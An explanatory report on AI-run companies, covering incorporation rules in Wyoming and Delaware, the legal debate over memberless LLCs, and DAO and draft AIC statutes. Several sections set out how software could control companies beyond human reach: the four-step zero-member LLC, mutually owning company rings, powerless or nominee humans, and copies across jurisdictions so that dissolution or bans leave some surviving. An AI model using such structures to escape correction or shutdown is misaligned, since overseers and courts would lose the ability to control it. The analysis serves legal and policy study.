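# Companies formed and controlled by AI systems, and whether incorporation rules can limit their number

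## How companies are formed and why the number of new ones matters

An AI-run company is one in which an AI system makes the everyday decisions, whether or not a human owns the company or can overrule the system. The law treats software as property, not as a legal person, so an AI system cannot own anything, make a contract in its own right or go to court. A company can do all of these things, and an AI system that controls a company can act through it. Legal scholars have argued since 2014 that existing company law allows this with no human in charge, and since 2026 vendors have sold services that let AI agents file the incorporation papers. A government that wanted to limit the number of such companies would probably look first at its incorporation rules, meaning the forms, fees and checks required to form a company.

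### What a company gives to whoever controls it

A legal entity is an organisation the law treats as an actor that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. In *Algorithmic Entities*, the law professor Lynn LoPucki (2018) shows why this status matters with the example of a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom. The program might collect its bitcoin without a company, but it could not then lease an office, open a bank account, sue a debtor or order goods online for delivery, because these require an identity that other people accept. If it invented a human identity, it would be committing fraud, which someone may discover at any time. It could lawfully form a company instead, and a company can send a different employee to each meeting without seeming odd.

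Owning a company, managing it and controlling it are different things. Owners have a claim on the profits and on whatever remains when the company closes. Managers make the daily decisions and sign for the company. Control is the power to have the final say over what the company does, for instance by replacing the managers. In a traditional corporation, the shareholders own the company and elect a board of directors to manage it. The limited liability company, or LLC, is a more flexible US form whose owners are called "members". In *Business Law Beyond Business*, the law professor Shawn Bayern describes two starting points for an LLC, one in which the members manage the company themselves and one in which they choose managers. From there, the founders can change almost everything by agreement.

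Outsiders can find it hard to tell who controls a company. The manager on paper may be a nominee, a person who lends their name and follows someone else's instructions. The owner on paper may be a shell company, which has no business of its own and exists to hold assets or other companies. The natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company is the beneficial owner. A company is still AI-run if an AI system manages it while a human keeps ownership and final authority. LoPucki's term "algorithmic entity" is narrower. It covers only entities in which software makes the decisions without human involvement, and it excludes cases where the software's author can still modify it.

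Founders also choose which law governs the company. Under the internal affairs doctrine, a company's governance follows the law of the place where it was formed, wherever it operates. LoPucki points out that a company can incorporate almost anywhere and do business almost anywhere else. A founder in Ohio or Osaka can therefore choose Wyoming's company law without going there.

### Forming an LLC in Wyoming

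Many founders choose Wyoming. It is the least populous US state, but it has passed Delaware in incorporations per head, according to *Senators Vow Crack-Down On Wyoming-Based LLC Fraud* (Madison, 2026). In absolute numbers, only Florida, Texas, California, Delaware and New York are ahead of it, according to *Wyoming ranks 6th in the nation for new businesses formed in May* (Wyoming Public Media, 2026).

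The founder begins by sending the Secretary of State a short document, the articles of organisation. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Article 2*, the part of the state's LLC act that deals with formation, the articles have to give the company's name and the name and street address of its registered agent, with the agent's written consent attached. They need not name an owner or a manager. At least one "person" must sign as organiser, but a company counts as a person for this purpose, and the organiser need not become a member, as the formation service LegalZoom notes. An individual who signs does so under penalty of perjury, and a knowing falsehood can bring a fine of up to $1,000 and six months in jail. Proof of identity is another matter. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Instructions to Form or Register a New Business* tell online filers to have a name search, an acquaintance with the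 statutes and a Visa or Mastercard, and mention no identity document. (Names that begin with the letter A, such as A Red Wagon LLC, have to go in on paper for manual review.)

Filing to form an LLC in Wyoming costs $100, plus $3.75 if done online. Harbor Compliance's *Wyoming Articles of Organization* estimates a wait of three to five business days, while File.Business' *How to form an LLC in Wyoming for $0 service fee* (2026) estimates one to two. Since July 2026, the state has been allowed to charge up to $5,000 for faster processing, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Secretary of state-expedited filings*.

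A registered agent is a person or firm that accepts lawsuits and official mail for a company at an address in the state. Founders from elsewhere usually hire one. TRUiC's *Wyoming LLC Cost* (2024) lists prices from $0 to $150 or more, and some formation agents (businesses that file company papers for clients) include the first year free. An agent could check who the client is, but state law does not require it. WyoFile's *Senate panel advances bill to increase accountability for commercial registered agents* (2026) explains that an agent must collect only contact information and does not have to know who owns the company. One office building of 4,125 square feet in Sheridan, Wyoming, is the address of hundreds of thousands of businesses.

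Even a registered agent's written consent doesn't guarantee that a company's filings are accurate. Madison describes an 80-year-old woman in Lander who began receiving mail for an LLC she had never heard of, because its filings listed her home as the registered agent's address. A bill requiring agents to keep owners' names and addresses died in a House committee in 2026, according to WyoFile's *Lawmakers look to curb fraud enabled by Wyoming's limited business regulations*. According to *Who is Riley Park?* (Lodewyk, 2026), legislators return to the subject on 11 December 2026.

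The members may next adopt an operating agreement, a private contract that sets out each member's share, who manages the company and how decisions are made. Wyoming does not require one, according to LegalZoom, and the founder does not file it with the articles. Members can write it for free or pay a lawyer to draft it. The state therefore does not collect the document that would reveal the most about who controls the company when it is formed.

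A company first has to name a particular human to an official when it applies for its federal tax number, the employer identification number (EIN). The application is free, and according to the IRS's *Apply for an employer identification number (EIN) online*, applicants get a number within minutes. They must give the Social Security number or individual taxpayer number of a "responsible party", the person who controls the company. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, part of the IRS, says this must be a natural person unless the applicant is a government body. Each responsible party can obtain one number a day. The IRS's *Employer identification number* adds that nominees may not apply, and that founders whose business is mainly outside the United States cannot apply online and must use phone, fax or post. Applying by fax takes about four business days for domestic applicants, and applying by post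 takes about four weeks.

Once the state has approved the company and it has a tax number, the founder can apply for a bank account. Anti-money-laundering rules require US banks to identify their customers, so a bank will usually ask who owns or controls the company as well as asking for its documents. The time this step takes is the hardest to predict, because each bank runs its own checks and can refuse the application.

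Keeping the company registered costs little. Wyoming charges $60 a year, or 0.02% of the company's assets in the state if those exceed $300,000. Delaware is more expensive. Shumaker's *Delaware's New Fee and Tax Increases* (2026) lists an increase in the state's annual LLC tax from $300 to $400, which applies retroactively from 1 January 2026 according to Withum's *Delaware Businesses Face Increased Annual Taxes and Filing Costs*.

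### Which of these costs AI removes

AI can draft a company's articles and operating agreement, fill in the forms and track deadlines. This saves only a little money, because the paperwork was already cheap. File.Business charges nothing for it beyond the state's fee, and TRUiC's guide lists a competitor at $29.

Using AI saves more in running a company than in forming it. LoPucki argues that human-run companies have been slow to multiply because each one needs someone to run it. A founder who wants a second copy of a business must find another person to run it, motivate that person and risk choosing badly. Putting the same person in charge of both copies gives a court a reason to disregard their legal separation. Software needs no recruiting, and a second copy of it behaves like the first. A company with no salaries to pay can also survive on an income too small to support an employee.

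Anyone forming a company still faces the state fee, the wait, the bank's checks and the need for a human with a taxpayer number. For someone who wants a thousand Wyoming LLCs, the supply of identified humans is a tighter limit than money. Filing costs $103,750, a modest sum for a funded business. But if one person serves as responsible party for all of them, getting the tax numbers takes a thousand days, or close to three years. Ten people could do it in a hundred days.

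That limit applies only to companies that need a federal tax number (EIN). An LLC exists as soon as its articles take effect, and some LLCs without employees don't need an EIN for federal tax purposes, though they may want one to open a bank account. It is therefore possible to form many empty companies by paying only the state fee for each.

### The founding rate and the stock of companies

The founding rate is the number of new companies formed in a given period, whereas the stock is the number that exist at one moment. Delaware House Democrats' *Harris Introduces Legislation to Modernize Delaware’s Corporate Fee Structure* (2026) reports a stock of more than two million entities with a legal home in Delaware. Official figures do not always separate the two measures. Wyoming's Secretary of State told legislators that filings rose from 675,000 in fiscal year 2024 to more than 830,000 in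 2025, and that revenue rose from $50.5 million to $59.6 million. Revenue per filing was therefore roughly $75 and then $72, between the $60 annual charge and the $100 formation fee, which suggests that the count includes both renewals and new companies.

Organisational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies populations of organisations much as biologists study populations of animals, has a standard model of the founding rate. In it the rate depends on N, the number of organisations of the same kind that already exist:

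rate = exp(a + bN − cN²), with b and c both positive.

The term bN represents familiarity. As Carroll (1996) explains in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, the first organisations of a new kind face wary investors, suppliers and customers who need educating, and sometimes hostile rules. Each further example makes the form look more normal, though the hundredth adds much less than the second. The term cN² represents crowding, as more organisations draw on the same limited pool of money, customers or members. Foundings speed up as N grows from a low level, then slow down once the effect of crowding outweighs that of familiarity. The slope of the exponent is b − 2cN, so the founding rate peaks at N = b/(2c).

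With b = 0.02 and c = 0.0001, values chosen only for the arithmetic, the founding rate peaks at N = 100, at about 2.7 times its starting level. It returns to its starting level at N = 200 and falls to a twentieth of that level by N = 300. The constant a covers everything that does not depend on N. A formation fee would presumably change a, which would scale the rate by the same factor at every N and leave the peak at N = 100.

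Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, tested several such models on the national labour unions of the United States from 1836 to 1985. In the models that fitted best, foundings first rose and then fell as unions became more numerous. Carroll reports a matching pattern in the total numbers of newspapers, banks, breweries and many other kinds of organization, which grew slowly, then quickly, then levelled off and declined. Between 1885 and 1981 there were 2,149 American car makers, most of them small and now forgotten. More than 3,000 other attempts never produced a car.

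The model's account of familiarity fits AI-run companies well enough, since banks and customers who have dealt with a few will find the next one less strange. Its account of crowding is more doubtful. The model describes organisations that depend on the same resources, as breweries or unions do, but an LLC is a legal form that any trade can use, and a dormant one uses almost nothing. Crowding could therefore set in very late, or only among companies that compete for the same customers.

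The link between founding rate and stock is simpler and needs no theory of crowding. In a steady state, where as many companies close each year as open,

stock = founding rate × average lifetime.

If 50,000 companies open every year and last six years on average, 300,000 exist at any time. Doubling the average lifetime would add as many companies as doubling the number founded each year. An annual charge mainly affects how long companies last, because it gives owners a reason to let idle ones lapse, though a $60 charge gives them only a weak reason. AI may also lengthen lifetimes, since many small firms close when the owner retires, falls ill or loses interest. LoPucki thinks even a simple program running a vending-machine business might continue for many years, until conditions changed in a way it could not handle.

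### Selection among cheap companies

A large number of companies is not a harm in itself. The worry is about which ones would come to make up the total. LoPucki observes that an AI-run company whose operations are all online can reproduce by forming a new entity and copying its software into it, and lists reasons why it might. Copies in several jurisdictions are hard to destroy, since a court that dissolves one leaves the others standing. Copies also hedge against new laws. If ten jurisdictions each have a 90% chance of banning such companies, a company with a copy in each can expect one to survive. (If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 65%.)

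In Carroll's account of organisational ecology, populations change mainly because some organisations replace others, and much less because individual organisations adapt. Two kinds of AI-run company could start out equal in number. One pays its surplus to its owners and stays constant in number. The other spends its surplus on renewal fees and new copies, and grows by 10% a year. After 25 years, the second kind would outnumber the first by almost eleven to one. This could happen without any owner wanting it, since an ordinary instruction such as "reinvest the profits" might be enough to cause it.

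This argument is theoretical and depends on conditions that may not hold. Selection cannot act on exact copies, so the companies have to differ, either because their founders gave them different instructions or because the software changes itself. Each copy also has to bring in enough money to pay for its fees, its agent and its computing. Customers therefore partly determine which companies survive, although a company can also survive by fraud. The argument is strongest for companies that no human can overrule, because an owner who keeps control can stop the copying.

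The speed of the process depends on the founding rate. Hannan and Freeman argue that if no new organisations were founded, variety could only shrink as existing ones disappeared. Selection among existing companies would continue, but no company could create others like itself.

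## The case that software can already control a company and that states cannot prevent it

An owner who keeps control of an AI-run company can stop it from multiplying. Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that US law already lets a founder create a company with no such owner, using ordinary documents. Lynn LoPucki accepts most of this argument and extends it to corporations and to other countries, but is alarmed by the possibility, which Bayern considers useful. Neither expects anyone to stop the practice, Bayern because he doubts that courts could and LoPucki because he doubts that legislatures could.

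### How an operating agreement hands decisions to a program

A program that moves money through a bank has to use somebody else's account, but it can hold and spend bitcoin without a bank, as *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) observed. In Bayern's example, a program runs a network of vending machines and pays people in bitcoin to install and stock them. Their labour is an input to the business, like disk space. Meir Dan-Cohen had already imagined an ownerless business in 1986, a corporation that bought back all of its own shares. Unlike that corporation, the vending program is not a legal person, so it needs a company to act through.

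An LLC's operating agreement can make rights and duties depend on what a program outputs. Bayern points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that some businesses already pay their owners by formulas that only software calculates, and that the result binds everyone even if no human understands the details of the calculation. An agreement could equally provide that the LLC will buy, sell or sue whenever the program outputs an instruction to do so.

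*Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, sets out the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle, under which an agreement can adopt the state or actions of any physical system as the acts of the company. The system only has to produce output that someone could prove to a court, so it need not be intelligent.

A promise to do whatever a program outputs may be too vague to enforce, but Bayern replies that US courts enforce far vaguer agreements and that the drafter can make this one as precise as necessary. A bigger problem for a founder who wants the program to be independent is that an LLC's members can normally amend the operating agreement. A founder who remains the only member can therefore end the program's authority by changing the agreement.

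### The zero-member LLC

Bayern's solution is for the founder to leave. The procedure has four steps:

1. The founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the program determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment the program runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

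The resulting company owns its own software, and nobody inside it has the power to overrule that software. Creditors can still sue the company, regulators can regulate it, and the state can bring proceedings to dissolve it. If the program fails to answer a lawsuit, the company loses, so Bayern suggests that the founder could retain a lawyer at the start, with authority only to defend the company.

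The fourth step is the controversial one. More than twenty states, including Wyoming, base their LLC law on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under the act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that this limit, which seems to rule out a permanent zero-member company, is only a default rule. The act lists the provisions that an operating agreement cannot override, and the 90-day limit is not on the list, so the founder can extend or delete it. New York's statute is more explicit, giving a memberless LLC 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Virginia lets an LLC start with no members and sets no default time limit.

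Legislators wrote these rules with ordinary situations in mind. If the last member of an LLC that holds a family's assets dies, the children might have thirty days to decide whether to join. Lawyers also form "shelf" LLCs, which have no members until a client needs one. These temporary gaps are very different from a plan for a company never to have members again.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes that inference in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), arguing that the statutes allow memberless LLCs only for brief periods. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, so in Scherer's view an LLC that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Scherer also argues that the model act allows only members or managers to run an LLC, and that New York's use of "his or her" for managers suggests legislators expected humans to have ultimate control. LoPucki, who otherwise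 builds on Bayern's work, also calls the argument for memberless LLCs questionable under both the New York statute and the model act.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, answers that a statute's definitions do not override its operative provisions. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section of the same statute allows an LLC to continue with no members. The model act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so every LLC meets the requirement to be one or the other. Nor do the statute's pronouns mean that managers must be human, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. Bayern adds that a company continues to exist after dissolution, during a winding-up period that can last for years and that non-members can run.

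Bayern makes the stronger argument on definitions and pronouns. The point about winding up is weaker, because a company in that phase is supposed to be closing its affairs, so a founder who wants a permanent business gains only a delay. The parties can clearly set "such other period" to a different number of days. Whether they can make it unlimited is a harder question, and a judge could reasonably rule either way.

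### Two companies that own each other

A founder can avoid that question by forming two LLCs, giving each an operating agreement that defers to the program, and making each a member of the other. The founder then withdraws from both, leaving each company as the other's only member. Because each company has a member at all times, the 90-day rule never applies.

LoPucki doubts the zero-member LLC but thinks this ring probably works in all or nearly all US states. Corporation law restricts a similar arrangement. In Delaware, a subsidiary cannot vote the shares it holds in its parent, because the parent's directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes typically contain no such ban, and A and B would not need to vote anyway, because their operating agreements already determine what each company does.

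A simple chain of shell companies, each owning the next, still needs somebody to own the company at the top. Closing the chain into a ring removes that need. Bayern notes that putting A and B in different states could make it harder for an opponent to gather evidence or find a court with authority over both. LoPucki describes longer rings that run through several countries, including countries that do not collect owners' names. Even if the governments along such a ring pooled their records, they could not see that it was closed, though a lawsuit might reveal this.

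Founders could keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and each paid a small sum to join, whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision. The founder pays 20 of them in advance to vote no, though 11 would be enough. In practice, four sympathisers could achieve much the same by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere. A court can dissolve a deadlocked LLC if a member asks, but courts rarely do so, and the members could promise in advance not to ask. A law that only required every LLC to have a human member would not prevent this kind of company.

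### Corporations and partnerships

Bayern thought this could not work for a corporation, because corporation statutes require a board of natural persons. LoPucki disagrees, because Delaware's statute puts a corporation under its board's direction unless the statute or the corporation's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation in Delaware in 2016. Its certificate stated that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. The Delaware Secretary of State granted the charter.

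LoPucki concludes that no human has to take part in managing a Delaware corporation, citing the statute, other scholars' readings of it and this charter. The charter is the weakest evidence of the three, because nobody was contesting the clause when the state accepted it. A recent paper, *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, instead describes current law as requiring natural persons to manage corporations while letting legal persons manage other kinds of firm. It recommends confining AI managers to private firms that are not corporations.

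If LoPucki is right, the ring works with corporations as well. Parent Corporation and Subsidiary Corporation manage each other. Parent holds all of Subsidiary's shares and issues none of its own. Neither has a board, and one program runs both. The founder might still have a claim to Parent, because a few courts have held that the people who set up a corporation can own it even if it never issued stock. To prevent this, LoPucki proposes that the founder act through another company, which renounces any ownership and then dissolves, leaving nobody to make the claim. Subsidiary could still make large deals. A buyer's lawyers would want proof that it had authorised the sale, and Subsidiary could show them its certificate and Parent's written consent.

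Many other US business forms allow similar arrangements. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state corporation statutes, lets a sole shareholder abolish the board and take over its powers, and that shareholder can be an LLC the program controls. A limited partnership needs a general partner and a limited partner, but both can be shell companies, so the founder has to create three entities in all. Two shells can form a general partnership simply by signing an agreement.

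If a company must have a human director, it can hire a nominee. LoPucki notes that contracts for nominee directors typically let the client dismiss them at any time without a reason, and cites two people who each held more than 4,000 directorships. Directors almost everywhere have a legal duty to act in the company's interests, which forbids them from just following a shareholder's orders, but LoPucki finds that many follow orders anyway. Control of a listed company is harder to hide, because investors expect well-known directors and US law requires anyone with more than 5% of the shares to disclose who they are. LoPucki thinks software would have to commit securities fraud to control such a company without revealing that it is software.

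### English, German and Swiss law

LoPucki also examined eight jurisdictions outside the United States, choosing the type of company in each that was most open to control by software. All eight required the company to have an owner from the start but let another company be that owner. The table gives the findings as of 2018.

| Jurisdiction and form | Ring ownership allowed? | Humans required | Who receives the owners' names |
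| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cayman Islands LLC | Yes | None | Nobody |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | Weak prohibition | None | The public |
| UK company | No | One director | The public |
| Chinese LLC | Yes | One director and one supervisor | The government (founders only) |
| German GmbH | Yes | One director | The public |
| Japanese LLC | Yes | One representative | The government |
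| Indian limited liability partnership | Yes | Two designated partners | The government |
| Swiss LLC | No | One managing director | The public |

LoPucki regards the humans required in most of these places as agents whom software could hire, instruct and replace. India's designated partners, for instance, file documents and pay penalties, but the law gives them no independent say over the business. Switzerland and China are the exceptions, because their rules give the humans real responsibilities for managing or supervising the company. For the United Kingdom, LoPucki suggests adding two companies to the board to outvote the human director.

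Bayern and colleagues, who include specialists in German, Swiss and English law, are more cautious. German lawyers have argued since 1915 about what happens when a limited company, or GmbH, loses its last member, which it can do by buying back or inheriting its own shares. The prevailing opinion is that such a company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. Some lawyers think any act that would produce one is void, and a few think it could last indefinitely. One of the main arguments against permanence is that a company without members has no body that can make decisions. Bayern and colleagues point out that software could make those decisions. However, a GmbH must still have a human director. Some lawyers have challenged this rule on constitutional grounds, but the German Constitutional Court upheld a similar one in 2016.

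Bayern and colleagues also say that a GmbH's single member must be a natural person, but LoPucki's account allows the member to be a company. LoPucki is probably right, since German business groups routinely hold subsidiaries this way. GmbHs that own one another in a ring might therefore avoid the old debate about memberless companies, but they would still need directors.

The Swiss analysis comes from Daniel Häusermann, one of Bayern's co-authors, who developed it further in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a response to Bayern's work. Every Swiss private-law entity must have a supreme governing body made up of humans, and Swiss law forbids both a company that owns all of itself and a ring of companies that own one another. A board can delegate daily management, and the directors are then normally liable only for how they chose, instructed and supervised the managers.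 Swiss courts might refuse that protection to directors who delegate to software and hold them responsible for its decisions as if they were their own. A shareholder could promise to cover a director's losses, so software could run the business in practice, but a court could always hold a human responsible.

A Swiss foundation never has members, which makes it seem better suited to software control. Its founder dedicates assets to a purpose, such as maintaining an online archive. But the authorities require at least three human trustees and supervise the foundation permanently. A foundation that existed only to keep a program running, with no benefit to anyone else, might not have a lawful purpose.

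English law offers more room through the limited liability partnership (LLP), which needs two members but no board. Two companies can be the members, and their agreement can adopt a program's acts as the partnership's own. Bayern and colleagues consider this fairly safe. They also describe a bolder version in which both members withdraw on the same day. This avoids the rule that makes a sole remaining member personally liable after six months, because no member remains. But it also leaves nobody to sign the accounts, so the registrar could eventually strike the partnership off for failing to file. Any creditor could also ask a court to wind it up.

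These findings weaken the claim that software can control a company wherever it is formed. Outside the United States, founders usually need to find a compliant human, and in some countries that person takes on serious liability. The findings weaken the claim less for the United States, where Bayern's argument requires only one state to allow the structure. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the other states would then recognise it.

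### Whether a court would refuse

Bayern thinks there is a simpler worry behind Scherer's technical points: judges would find a company with no humans in it absurd and look for a way to reject it. He replies that judges will face the question only in concrete disputes. In his example, a robot uses a memberless LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who owns it and sue. Bayern asks what legal wrong they have suffered and what the court should order. The court could return the house to the seller, who has already been paid, or let the state seize and sell it, and neither seems fair. An online service run through such an LLC might have completed millions of transactions before anyone objected.

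Business law has also accepted strange structures before. Lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a loophole. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), the House of Lords recognised one, although many believed Parliament had never intended to allow it. In 2018 Vermont went further and authorised LLCs that use blockchain technology for all or part of their governance. Bayern takes this as a sign that legislators want more automation in companies.

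The house is a convenient example because the LLC has paid its bills and harmed nobody. If it had taken customers' deposits and delivered nothing, the customers could clearly sue. A court could order payment from the company's assets, or wind the company up, without deciding whether an LLC can exist permanently without members. This partly supports Bayern, since that question could go unanswered for years while such companies operated, but it also means that courts could deal with the harmful ones one by one. The comparison with one-person companies also has a limit, because a one-person company has a person the judge can question.

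The argument still rests on statutes and analogies. Bayern's 2019 reply cites no court ruling on the zero-member LLC or the ring, and Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over the English techniques when they wrote about them. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a legal clinic at the school that was still exploring whether an AI could be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO, an organisation whose rules and votes run through programs on a blockchain.

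Bayern argues that even an adverse ruling might change little. Operating agreements are private, so someone would have to discover the arrangement and then prove it. Its backers could rewrite the documents during the court case, or name a false member from the beginning. These tactics would probably work for a while, but they involve deceiving courts or officials. A founder willing to do that could have used a false name from the start and would hardly need a lawful structure.

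### What removing the last human changes

Bayern sees few drawbacks in letting software control companies, and the publisher's description of Bayern's *Autonomous Organizations* calls the prospect less frightening than it might sound. The main reason is that a company without humans adds little to what software can already do. If a single LLC owner is willing to sign whatever a program recommends, the program has nearly all the practical powers it would have in a company with no members. Companies already own most AI systems, and the people who run those companies can hand over as many decisions to the systems as they like.

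LoPucki answers that a company is more dangerous without the collaborator, for three reasons:

- It can be more ruthless. Almost any human would stop somewhere, but software feels no sympathy unless its makers have built some in.
- It is harder to deter. A government can threaten to jail a human controller, and friends and colleagues can apply pressure of their own. A company with no human in control risks only the resources it spends on a plan.
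- It is easier to copy, because no copy needs a new person to run it.

The argument about ruthlessness depends on how people build the software and on how closely a human collaborator would have watched it. Someone who signs everything without reading it provides no restraint. The argument about deterrence is stronger, but deterrence depends less on human control than LoPucki suggests, because much of it comes from having a human who can be punished, even one who makes no decisions. A company whose nominee director takes orders from software still counts as an algorithmic entity under LoPucki's definition, because the nominee cannot control the program. But the police can arrest the nominee, and a nominee who fears arrest may resign or talk.

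Bayern and LoPucki also differ on how much liability the founder would face. LoPucki lists avoiding liability among the reasons for launching such a company. A founder might tell the software only to maximise profit and then withdraw. If the software later arranged a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it, though they could perhaps bring a lesser charge of recklessness. In the 2014 essay, Bayern argues that a designer could be liable in negligence for launching a dangerous system, and that forming an LLC does not excuse people from liability for their own wrongs. Both could be right, since intent is harder to prove than carelessness. A victim would have to identify the founder before recovering damages from them.

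How much this affects the total number of AI-run companies depends on how many founders would want to give up control. LoPucki's examples include terrorists, donors who don't trust charities to follow their instructions, and people who are merely curious. Bayern adds programmers who enjoy the challenge and customers who want a service that charges no more than it costs to run. Founders seeking profit have less reason to give up control, because they could program the company to send them its surplus but could no longer fix the software when it went wrong. Most AI-run companies will therefore probably keep a human who can overrule the software, so a ban on ownerless companies would barely reduce the number of AI-run companies.

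### The four changes and the market for charters

Bayern has said that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked this. LoPucki objects that Bayern never explains what the amendment would say, and argues that prevention would take four changes. Governments would have to regulate artificial general intelligence directly, requiring certain features in its programming and checking that developers had installed them. They would also have to prohibit software from controlling legal entities, and make every entity reveal its beneficial owners so that the police could identify those with none. Finally, they would have to trace international payments automatically and in real time, which would mean rewriting treaties.

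Each change has problems. Limits on programming could weaken military systems, so governments might resist them. A ban on control by software needs a definition of control, and Bayern doubts that anyone could draw a clear line between an autonomous company and a nearly autonomous one. Most definitions would permit a company in which a human can amend the operating agreement but never does. Disclosure works only if someone checks the answers, and researchers posing as customers have found many formation agents willing to skip the identity check.

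LoPucki's deeper objection is that governments compete for the income they earn from registering companies. Fees and taxes on companies supplied 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. A state that banned control by software would lose some of this income to its rivals without preventing such control, because founders could form their companies in a state with no ban and existing companies could move their registration there. LoPucki argues that the state with the fewest restrictions will win this competition.

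Privacy advocates and people who use anonymous companies to hide money would also resist, because they oppose disclosure. LoPucki thinks AI-run companies might join the debate themselves, since the US Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* (2010) that corporations may spend money to influence elections. They might also challenge a ban under the constitutional rules on interstate commerce and equal protection.

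The competition argument is convincing for a single state acting alone. It is less convincing for a national government, which depends far less on incorporation fees, as the law professor Roberta Romano acknowledges in a passage LoPucki quotes. LoPucki's evidence that reform was out of reach included a 2016 estimate that a federal bill on ownership disclosure had a 1% chance of passing. But Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act less than five years later, although the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from its reporting rules in 2025.

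## The case for giving AI-run companies a registered legal form

John Nay read much the same LLC law as Bayern and LoPucki and concluded that states should register AI-run companies. Nay founded Norm Ai, a firm that encodes law and regulation into AI systems. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law", he and the law professor Daniel Gervais argued that nothing in the law of several US states clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. They proposed deliberately giving such systems a legal form so that courts and regulators have a legal entity to act against.

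Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, now argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that a ban would probably fail, because the people behind the technology will test the limits of any law. A registered company would give anyone it harmed a defendant to sue and assets to claim, and its records would let officials see what the AI agent had done. If the United States offers no legal form for this kind of business, they expect it to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach, though they give no evidence of founders moving. They also note that people once contested the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation, and later adopted both widely.

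### What Wyoming's DAO law allows

Wyoming had already tried a registered form for companies that rely on software. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) lets an LLC become a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) by declaring itself one in its articles. DAOs use smart contracts, which are programs that carry out a transaction automatically when set conditions occur. Founders could originally choose a "member managed" DAO, run by its members, or an "algorithmically managed" one, run by the smart contract.

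The second option seems to let software run a company alone, subject to two conditions. Every DAO needed at least one member, and an algorithmically managed DAO could form only if its smart contracts could be updated. Neither condition clearly required a human. A company could be the member, because the ordinary LLC act fills the gaps in the DAO act, and the DAO act did not specify who had to be able to update the contracts.

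Within a year, the Wyoming Legislature's *An Act relating to corporations* (2022) abolished the two types and gave management to the members, or to the members together with any applicable smart contracts. It removed the wording that had let founders choose a different arrangement in their own documents. It also added a ground for dissolution, which applies when a DAO is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". Any interested party can ask a court to dissolve a DAO on that ground, and the court must do so if it finds the ground proved.

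An AI system can still do most of the work in a Wyoming DAO. Although a language model is not itself a smart contract, founders could write one that releases money whenever the model signs with a particular key, which would let the model buy, sell and pay suppliers. The model could not be a member or the only manager, and the company could not lawfully continue once no human controlled it, which rules out the two-company ring. But the statute does not define control or require the human to review anything, so someone who could replace the code but never looked at it would probably count as controlling the company.

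These limits apply only to LLCs that choose to be DAOs, because the 2021 act expressly leaves the law for every other LLC unchanged. A DAO must also include "DAO" or "LAO" in its name, warn members in its documents that their rights may be reduced, and amend its articles each time it changes its smart contracts. A founder who wants no human in charge can avoid all these rules by forming an ordinary Wyoming LLC and relying on Bayern's arguments. Wyoming is therefore stricter about human control in DAOs than in ordinary LLCs, which gives the founders it would most need to catch a reason not to register as DAOs.

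Other legislatures have produced variations on the theme:

- Tennessee's law of 2022 kept the choice between management by members and management by smart contract.
- The Marshall Islands' law of the same year opened a similar LLC to foreign groups, which have to identify the largest holders of voting rights.
- Utah's law of 2023 requires a DAO to publish its code and put it through quality checks.
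- Wyoming's nonprofit form, added in 2024, needs at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose.

None of these laws makes an AI system an owner. Their main purpose is to help crowds of token holders act together without being personally liable for one another's debts. By contrast, an AI-run company with a single owner may have too few people involved.

### Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company

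Delaware's proposal is specifically for AI agents. A state committee studied the subject for a year and produced a draft bill in June 2026. Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for it. But in April, the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, and Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to Delaware's initiative.

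The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a new entity called an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). It would also create a regulatory sandbox, a temporary scheme in which firms test products under supervision while the state suspends some of its rules. AICs would operate only inside the sandbox. An AIC's manager would have to be an AI agent, defined as software that pursues predetermined goals without routine human supervision. If the company lost its agent, the owner would have to run it and appoint another agent within 30 days.

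Each AIC has exactly one member. An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC, and an AIC that loses its member must dissolve. These rules exclude Bayern's zero-member company and the simplest ring. They may not exclude a longer ring, because an AIC could own an ordinary LLC, which could be the member of an AIC. The committee that admits companies to the sandbox might notice this in an application, but would have more trouble noticing it if it were set up later.

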